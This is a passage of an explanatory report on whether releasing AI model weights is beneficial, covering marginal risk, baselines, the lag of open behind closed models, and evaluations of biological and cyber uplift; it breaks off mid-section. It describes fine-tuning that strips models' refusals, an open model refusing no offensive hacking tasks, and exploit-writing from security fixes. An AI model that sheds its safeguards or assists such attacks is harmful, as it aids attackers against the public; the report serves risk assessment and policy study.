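# What determines whether releasing an AI model's weights is beneficial

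## What releasing weights changes, and the questions a decision must answer

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer or a description into a picture. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can have hundreds of billions of them. During training, a computer program runs a vast number of examples through the model and keeps adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But the finished weights are only data, so anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

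Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's service. They send text to the provider's computers and get text back, while the weights stay on those computers. Anthropic's Claude models work this way. OpenAI keeps its main GPT models closed too, though in August 2025 it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though people often confuse the two. An open-source release would include the training data and training code, so that others could rebuild the model, but few developers release those. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Exceptions include the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2, which Lambert (2026) counts as fully open in *Open Language Models*. Missing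 data limits what outsiders can learn about a model, such as whether a bias came from its training examples, but it hardly limits what they can do with the model, because the weights are enough to run and change it.

The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts, or a language community on its own texts. Other changes take less computation. Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on smaller hardware, pruning deletes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. The changed copy is called a derivative, and its maker can publish it too. This matters for safety because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training. If one skilled person removes the refusals and publishes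 the result, others can use it without having that skill.

### What publication changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identified five properties that set open-weight models apart from closed ones: more people get access, users can modify the model more freely, they can run it on their own machines, the developer cannot monitor what they do, and the developer cannot take the model back. Each property produces both benefits and risks, mostly through the same mechanism, so a developer cannot release the weights and get only the benefits.

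Releasing a model's weights lets universities and small companies that could never pay for a training run study the model and build on it, but it gives criminal groups the same access. Being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it, however. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then among the best open-weight models, on one's own premises took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Small models derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 would run on a personal computer. Renting machines from a cloud company lowers the barrier to running large models, but the remaining cost keeps out students and petty fraudsters while doing little to stop a government or a well-funded gang.

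Free modification lets users, rather than the developer, decide what a model should and should not do. Kapoor and colleagues count this as a benefit in its own right, because otherwise a handful of companies decide for everyone. They cite a research team that needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic remarks. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use the same freedom. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to evidence that users can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally, through harmless-looking fine-tuning, and that standard tests often miss the change.

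Running a model locally keeps data at home, which matters a lot in medicine and finance. It also works without a connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone. But the same privacy also hides misuse from everyone else. How much the developer can see depends on where the model runs. Companies that specialise in hosting open-weight models know which models they are serving, so a developer can arrange some monitoring with them. Monitoring is harder to arrange with a general cloud provider, and on a private machine the developer sees nothing. Monitoring also has drawbacks. Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance and the leaking of sensitive inputs among the risks of closed models.

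The fifth property, permanence, is what makes the decision so serious. A repository such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider that a real obstacle for casual users. But removal does not affect copies that people have already saved or passed on. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which no single party controls distribution. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it, whereas a closed provider's fix reaches every user. Permanence does help researchers, because closed providers regularly retire their models, and then nobody can repeat experiments run on them.

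### The forms of access between closed and open

Developers have more than two options. The table sets out five, from the most controlled to the least.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's service | Send inputs and receive outputs | Nearly everything: the developer can log, filter and limit use, block users, change the model or withdraw it |
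| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the provider's machines | The same, plus which training examples to accept; the adapted copy stays in house |
| Access for vetted users | Test or study the model closely, sometimes with the weights | Who gets in and on what terms; over weights handed out, only an agreement |
| Gated download | Take the weights after registering or meeting conditions | The first handover, then whatever the licence can achieve in court |
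| Public weights | Run, change and pass on the model | The licence, and cooperation with hosting companies |

A developer loses the most control when a copy of the weights leaves its machines. Before that, mistakes are mostly reversible. For example, users can also train away a closed model's safeguards through hosted fine-tuning, but the provider can screen the training examples, mix safety training back in, and shut the account.

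Once other people have the weights, the developer depends on their honesty. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in early 2023, but the weights soon circulated among the public. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as proof of how hard such restrictions are to enforce. Licences are also hard to enforce. Those Lambert surveys include fees above a revenue threshold, rules about displaying the model's name, and bans on certain uses, and much of this has never been tested in court. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues report that Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. A licence can influence what large companies do with a model, because they have lawyers and something to lose, but it offers little protection against anyone else.

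Developers can also move along the range over time. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI opened its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to users of its service and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it met that deadline. Until the release, the company could still have changed its mind. Keeping weights closed is not perfectly secure either, because they can leak or be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

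### One deployment, or all of them

People debating open weights often fail to distinguish whether a particular deployment is beneficial from whether a release that permits every deployment is beneficial.

Judging a single deployment of a model isn't enough to decide whether the developer should have released the weights. Suppose a hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own servers to draft patient notes. Doctors check the drafts, patient data never leaves the building, and patients know whom to sue if something goes wrong. We can judge this deployment by looking at the hospital. Now suppose an extortion gang downloads the same weights on the same day to write malware, and a secret police force uses them to sort through dissidents' letters. These deployments are also easy enough to judge.

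Whether a release is beneficial depends on the combined effects of everyone who will run the model or a derivative of it, counting for each only the difference from what would have happened without the release. The developer must accept or refuse all of these effects together. It cannot release the weights to a hospital and withhold them from a gang, and once the weights are public it will often be unable to tell which is which. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about legitimate and malicious uses in general. Some of the deployers do not exist yet, and they will have better tools for modifying the model than anyone has on the day of release.

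This way of counting can weaken the case for or against a release. Even a thousand useful deployments do not justify a release that makes one sufficiently terrible attack likely enough. If a criminal used the model but already had an equally good tool, the crime does not show that the release was a mistake. Similarly, the hospital's gain counts in full only if the hospital had no other way to get it. If a closed service under a strict contract would have done nearly as well, only the small difference counts as a benefit of the release.

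A hospital manager can therefore reasonably approve the use of a model whose release was a mistake, because patients would benefit and refusing to use it would not undo the release. Conversely, even when releasing a model was the right decision, there may be many deployments of it that nobody should permit.

### From "open or closed" to added risk

In 2023 the public debate was largely about whether openness was good in itself. Supporters cited competition, science and transparency, while critics cited disinformation and bioweapons. That October, President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. While the department was preparing its report, Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it. They found that most earlier studies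 of misuse had not measured it.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US telecommunications agency, collected 332 public comments before publishing *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It adopted the marginal approach, counting a risk or benefit only if it differs between open-weight and closed models, is greater than what other technologies or less capable AI models already bring, and goes beyond what comes from weights that are already public. By this test, the agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, watch for warning signs, and keep the ability to act.

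NTIA acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model under this advice may arrive only after its release, when it is too late. The agency also warned that the marginal test does not justify releasing an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist. In July 2024, NTIA judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Models have changed a great deal since then, so a decision today cannot rely on that finding.

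The debate over banning open-weight models returned in the summer of 2026. Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia both opposed blanket bans (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026), and according to Mozilla, Washington considered a ban and decided against it. In August the White House went further and exempted American open-weight models from its plan for voluntary government testing before release (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that these models might have to undergo review later if their abilities jumped. The exemption has some logic, since the most capable models are closed and testing them gives early notice of what open ones will soon do. But it leaves out the only kind of model for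 which testing before release is the last chance to prevent harm.

The leading open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models, and Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had come out two days earlier, led the American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi about three months behind the best closed models and Ergo about six. In the autumn, the leading open-weight model on hacking and cyber defence was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it published Kimi's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Anyone deciding whether to release weights has to establish, among other things, whether such a precaution still works once strangers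 can retrain the model.

Someone who must make or judge such a decision needs answers to six questions:

- What could attackers and ordinary users already do without this release?
- How much would the model, with its safeguards gone, improve a person's chance of carrying out a biological, chemical or cyber attack?
- How little skill, money and time does it take to remove those safeguards?
- Can anyone find out who is running the model, and hold them responsible for what they do with it?
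- In the places where people will run it, do known laws bind everyone, the state included, and do independent courts enforce them?
- What good would people lose if the developer chose a narrower form of access instead?

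## Choosing what to compare the release with

Any estimate of what people could already do without a release depends on which tools one counts and how far ahead one looks. A new model may let people do nothing they couldn't do with existing open-weight models, but much that they couldn't do with a search engine. A developer who chooses the comparison therefore often has a large influence on the verdict.

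### One threat, six steps

Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk with a method adapted from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before they argue about its likelihood. The analyst goes through the method's six steps separately for each kind of misuse. One of their worked examples, from early 2024, is automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to search other software for exploitable flaws.

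1. Identify the threat: the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here individual hackers, small groups and state-sponsored teams might all use a model to look for flaws.
2. Establish the existing risk without open-weight models. Attackers have long used fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks. They also have a built-in advantage, because they need only one working flaw while defenders must worry about all of them.
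3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own code first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one hole does not expose the whole system.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open-weight model. A closed provider can watch its users, but it will struggle to tell an attacker's search from a security team's.
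5. Judge how easily people can defend against the new risk. Defenders can use language models too, and researchers had already used them to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

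Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk was low, but the same steps led them to the opposite conclusion for sexual images altered without the subject's consent. Although people had made such images with Photoshop for years, fine-tuned open-weight models let non-experts make them of a specific person. There were already victims, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, so nobody could stop them from spreading.

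Writing down the assumptions behind a verdict helps show when it is out of date. *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks open releases, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes reached users. Exploiting a flaw that a fix reveals is a different task from finding an unknown one, and the people using the model were researchers rather than criminals. Still, nobody should quote the 2024 verdict on hacking today without redoing steps four to six.

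Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot weigh risks against benefits and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. It also does not specify a baseline, so an analyst can compare a release with the world as it is, with a more restricted release of the same model, or with some other hypothetical.

### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is an attacker with no AI, only search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. As described in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), Amazon's safety framework comes close to this baseline, because the company looks for help from a model beyond what public research and existing tools such as internet search provide. The baseline suits experiments, because researchers can give one group a model and another group only the internet. It is less useful for judging a release, because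 any attacker with a computer can already download some AI model.

A developer can instead compare its model with the open-weight models already available. This baseline reflects what an attacker could download today, but it goes out of date quickly. For example, Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that the American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, on 16 October 2026, one day after Meta released a larger one, Muse Spark Open.

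Comparing a release with closed models takes more care, because the comparison should count only the abilities that attackers can actually get from those models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws in early 2026, to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare their defences. An equally capable open-weight model released at that time would have added a great deal to what criminals could use, even though it was no more capable than the best closed model.

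Anyone can buy access to most closed models, but attackers who do so face refusals, monitoring and account bans. These safeguards have large gaps, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. A fair comparison therefore assumes that attackers can still use the closed model for anything its safeguards don't stop in practice.

The comparison should also include price. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28. An open model can therefore add risk even if it is no more capable than a closed one, because an attacker can afford to run it many more times.

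Finally, a developer can compare the release with the models that others are likely to publish soon. This is the comparison a release decision really calls for, because a release has its effects over the following months and years, and other developers will also make progress during that time. But it depends on a forecast, which wishful thinking can easily bias.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. AISI found it better at hacking than any other open-weight model it had tested. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as the older Opus 4.5. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.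 On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it set.

| Baseline | What the attacker already has | What GLM-5.2 adds for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | Search engines, manuals, ordinary hacking tools | Almost certainly a lot: it can carry out part of a network attack by itself |
| Open-weight models already out | DeepSeek V4-Pro and weaker models | Something: it did better than V4-Pro |
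| Closed models as an attacker can use them | Opus 4.6 and similar models, behind safeguards | Nothing in ability, but it is cheaper, it does not refuse and nobody can cut off access |
| Models others will soon publish | Kimi K3, whose developer had announced the weights for the end of July | About a month's head start, if Kimi K3 proved as good at hacking |

So GLM-5.2 would pass a test that compared its abilities only with those of closed models, but fail one that compared it with the open models available at the time.

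### What three developers chose

Thinking Machines, an American company, compared its Inkling models with existing open-weight models, both as released and, as a worst case, with their refusals removed. It concluded that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous fields, and that defenders were already dealing with them. The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether an existing danger would be easier to exploit because Inkling can handle images and sound or is easy to customise.

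Reflection made nearly the same choice. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam's knowledge of biology with that of twelve other open-weight models. It rates Beam's effect on the risk of weapons, hacking and loss of control as "Limited", meaning no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam's effect looks larger against a baseline without AI, since it answered virology questions correctly more than twice as often as human experts did. But several of the other models did about as well as Beam.

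Inkling is one of the twelve models on Reflection's comparison list. It had passed because similar models were already out, and its release then helped the next model pass. The list does not include Muse Spark Open, which was published the day before Beam.

Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, recommend comparing an open release with closed models as well as existing tools (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). They would then match the precautions to how far the model is ahead of or behind the closed frontier. A model beyond that frontier gets the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. A model level with it gets standardised tests, and one well below it gets lighter treatment.

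Releases at the frontier deserve more care because, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points out, a model there may bring unfamiliar risks, while people increasingly understand the risks of models behind it. But the case of Mythos Preview shows a weakness in the scheme. If hardly anyone can use the best closed model, an open model that only equals it completely changes an attacker's options. Tse and colleagues partly account for this by setting lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed models of the same ability.

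Each of these baselines also suits the developer that chose it. Inkling and Beam came out when stronger open models were available, so a comparison with open models makes them look harmless. Z.ai's models have been better at hacking than other open models but worse than closed ones, so a comparison with closed models makes them look less dangerous. This doesn't prove bad faith, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 until it had finished its safety evaluations. But anyone judging a release should also ask for the results under the other baseline.

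### How far open models trail closed ones

Both the comparison with closed models and the forecast of what others will publish depend on how quickly open models catch up. Recent estimates of this lag range from three to seven months, and up to ten in one analysis.

| Estimate | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores | About 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |
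| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | An index of general ability | 4 months |
| Barry for Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking and cyber defence | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |

These comparisons mostly measure different things. Raschka used general scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI combines results on many subjects into one index. Hacking is a narrower skill, and in Epoch's figures open models appear to trail further in hacking than they do in general. AISI's results also vary with the length of the task. A model that can solve a short puzzle may fail at an attack that takes dozens of steps, and AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long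 plan. AISI treats its long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers can prepare their models for them, so public tests may understate the gap.

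The dates also differ. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, after Epoch's October estimate for hacking and before Raschka's calculation in December. We can't conclude that the hacking gap has since shrunk to three months, because Moonshot says it removed hacking data from that model.

A measured gap also describes only the past. AISI matched the open model with an older closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. As AISI itself notes, this doesn't show how long open developers will need to match today's best closed model. Its estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, comes from comparing open models with closed ones released up to February 2026. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and the earlier trend doesn't guarantee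 that open models will match those jumps as quickly.

A decision about a particular threat should use the estimate of the gap between open and closed models for that threat, with a wide margin. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A developer that releases weights early shortens that time.

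### "Someone else will release it anyway"

A popular argument for releasing a model's weights is that open development moves quickly, and withholding them achieves nothing if an equally capable model is about to appear. Uren (2026) applied similar reasoning to closed models in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that progress in open weights had made the debate about restricting access to Mythos irrelevant.

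The argument is partly right. If an equal model arrives in six months regardless, then after six months attackers would have had the ability anyway. But they wouldn't have had it during those six months. As a first approximation:

added harm = extra harm per month × number of months by which the release brings the ability forward

Suppose public access to a model causes ten units of harm a month, and a rival will release an equivalent model six months later. Releasing the first model adds 60 units of harm. Ignoring the rival would overstate this as 600 units over five years, and treating the release as harmless because of the rival would understate it as zero.

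Usually nobody knows when the rival will arrive. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it comes in six months and a 30% chance that it takes two years. The release then brings the ability forward by 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 24 = 11.4 months on average, nearly twice the most likely wait of six months. A small chance of a long delay matters a lot but is easy to forget when rivals seem to publish something every week.

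The same calculation applies to benefits. If others will offer an equal model in six months, a hospital or university also gains only six months of access from this release. A developer can't discount the harms because a rival model is coming and still count the benefits as permanent. If the harms exceed the benefits in every month, a shorter wait for the rival model reduces the net harm of the release but doesn't make it beneficial.

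The first months after a release may be the worst, because defenders have not yet patched their systems. Some harm also lasts after an equal model becomes available. If a terrorist uses the released model to cause an epidemic in the third month, the arrival of an equal model in the sixth month does not undo the damage.

"Equal" also hides several assumptions. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same when a company copies a less careful competitor:

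- Attackers know about the competitor's dangerous model. They may instead use a more famous one.
- They can switch to it easily. A model that needs expensive hardware is a poor substitute for one that runs on a laptop.
- They gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, since models have different strengths.

Accidents work differently from deliberate misuse. If a model gives dangerous health advice, releasing a second model with the same fault exposes more people to that advice, even when the first is just as easy to find.

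A deeper problem is that developers' forecasts depend on each other. If they all release their weights because each expects the others to, their forecasts come true, even though all of them might have preferred to wait. Under Meta's 2025 safety framework, for example, as Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the critical level of risk only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this rule could let two equally dangerous models each pass because the other exists.

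By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks made some allowance for competitors' models. OpenAI said it would relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a competitor had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and that it would admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions make sense for a closed service but are of little use for published weights, because the developer can't take the weights back if it has misjudged the competitor.

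Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline lower its safety standards on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers. They also describe a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold all five liable.

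The argument still carries weight for a developer in the middle of the field, such as Reflection, whose model came out among several of similar strength. It is much weaker for a developer that is ahead. If a company published the weights of the best closed model, that level of ability would probably become openly available sooner by roughly the measured gap between open and closed models, and perhaps by much longer if the model was far more capable than earlier ones.

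Anyone who argues that a rival will release a comparable model anyway should name that model, its expected release date and the evidence that it will match this one in the dangerous ability. Moonshot met part of this standard when it announced a date for Kimi K3's weights. A general belief that open models always catch up is not enough, particularly now that some developers have started to remove dangerous knowledge before release.

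### How small increases add up

Even when every comparison is accurate, small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to an unacceptable level. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection in the International AI Safety Report, and Tse and colleagues discuss it in their framework. If each new release carries 10% more risk than the last, every developer can truthfully report that its model adds only a little, but the increases compound. The risk more than doubles after eight releases, and after ten it is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the starting level.

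Small steps are also hard to detect. One test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* has only ten DNA-design problems, and on another, about dangerous pathogens, Beam ranked first of 13 models by 0.3 percentage points. A developer can reasonably call such a lead immaterial, and the next developer can do the same when it compares its own model with a group that now includes Beam.

The obvious remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Williams and colleagues give the models available in 2023 as an example of an earlier baseline. If developers had to compare every release with the models available on the same date, the tenth model in the series would show an increase of 160% instead of 10%, and a limit on the total would eventually prevent further increases.

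The main objection to a fixed baseline is that developers may have to withhold models even when doing so protects nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI justify taking competitors into account by arguing that once another developer has released a dangerous model without safeguards, one company's restraint does little to lower the total risk. If ten equivalent models are already public, refusing to publish an eleventh mostly deprives people of its benefits. A fixed baseline also seems unfair to the developer whose model happens to cross the limit, since most of the increase in risk came from earlier releases.

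A fixed reference date also doesn't account for changes in the world. Companies that sell DNA may get better at screening orders, and software makers may patch faster, so an ability that was alarming in 2023 would do less damage later. Thinking Machines says that a model held back today can become less risky as its surroundings change. Defences can also get worse. A sensible version of the rule would keep the reference date for measuring what models can do and regularly reassess how much capability society can withstand. Tse and colleagues propose a similar approach, with fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

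Testers need to rerun the old comparison as their methods improve, so the reference models should be open-weight ones, which no provider can retire.

The objection that restraint is a pointless sacrifice is strong when one company considers holding back alone. It is weaker when a government or an industry agreement can stop all the releases that would cross the limit, because then restraint does reduce the total. A developer could use the same set of tests to report both the increase over current open models and the increase since a fixed date. The first figure helps it judge its own contribution. The second would give a regulator grounds to intervene at the fifth small step, without waiting for a single large one.

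## Measuring help with biological and chemical weapons

After choosing what to compare a release with, a developer has to measure how much the model would help an attacker. Nobody can measure this directly for biological and chemical weapons, because attacks are rare and a fully realistic test would mean making a weapon. Researchers instead use exam questions, computer exercises, written attack plans, and laboratory work with safer materials. These substitutes can give different results because knowledge is only one of the things an attacker may lack. Models have outscored virologists on exams since early 2025, but in a large laboratory trial that summer, novices with AI finished the work no more often than novices without it.

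### The barriers an attacker has to get past

Uplift is how much using a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) divides a chemical or biological attack into a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. The attacker has to choose an agent and a target, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent, turn it into something deliverable and release it, while avoiding injury and arrest.

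If the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table below uses invented figures and only three steps. It compares two people, each with and without a model that helps only with planning.

| | Working plan | Materials and equipment | Laboratory work | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Novice with the model | 80% | 10% | 5% | 0.4% |
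| Trained biologist alone | 60% | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| Trained biologist with the model | 90% | 30% | 50% | 13.5% |

The model quadruples the novice's chance, but only to four in a thousand. It raises the biologist's chance by half, which adds 4.5 percentage points, fifteen times the novice's gain. There are far more novices than biologists, so we can't tell from either comparison alone which group to worry about more. A person who cannot get the materials has no chance with or without the model. Better advice makes the most difference to someone who has the materials and skills but would otherwise have followed a bad plan.

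People who doubt that AI adds much to the danger often point to "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that scientists learn by doing and cannot easily write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes or keeping samples sterile, in days under supervision or weeks alone. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, learning to adapt it to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. In their view, the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills.

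These estimates are based on the laboratory experience of scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, not on an experiment. Jia and colleagues also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international genetic engineering competition. But most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, which a lone attacker would lack.

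### Exams and computer tasks

Knowledge tests cost the least to run, and developers can easily repeat them for many models. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and found that they exceeded every human expert score on its knowledge tests. Lack of biological knowledge is no longer a plausible reason to consider the best models harmless.

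A high score is still weak evidence of uplift. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. A low score is more informative, because a model that fails the exam is unlikely to guide anyone through the work. Exams are therefore useful for ruling out weak models, but few models still score low. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference score on a test about dangerous human pathogens.

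Tasks that involve tools resemble real work more closely. In SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (2026), the model writes code and uses biology software to design DNA fragments, get orders past DNA suppliers' screening, or program a laboratory robot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, reports that AI models outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found more mixed results. Models gave stronger answers to biology questions but still had difficulty designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish (EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026)).

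Most of these tasks end with a program or another AI model checking the design, and nobody makes the DNA. In one small exception from *ABC-Bench*, researchers had a model write a robot program for a routine DNA-joining procedure and ran it in a real laboratory. The first drafts contained errors, which the model fixed in a single revision after seeing the error messages. Sequencing confirmed that the procedure then worked in all three attempts. Such a robot can do some of the manual work that would otherwise take a person weeks to learn, but the person would still need the robot, the materials and some way to notice a failed experiment.

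### Trials with people at a computer

To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people who use a model with people who work without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on a range of biology questions and coding tasks. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

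AI helped most with designing DNA fragments, where the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. It did not raise scores on a test that asked for long answers about virology. Novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. This pattern may be partly because novices can submit a model's short answer or working code without understanding it, while a long plan gives them more chances to go wrong.

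In other trials, participants write a whole attack plan, which experts grade. Gupta and colleagues describe an early one by the research organisation RAND. It compared teams that had the internet and a model from the summer of 2023 with teams that had only the internet. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, but only 15 teams took part. Such trials cover more of the attack than an exam does, and graders can spot a plan whose parts are correct but do not fit together. The trials cannot show whether anyone could carry the plan out.

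### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups came to an equipped laboratory for four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

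Participants worked on five tasks that together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common research virus as a stand-in. The tasks were measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring genetic material. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

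Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

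The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit:

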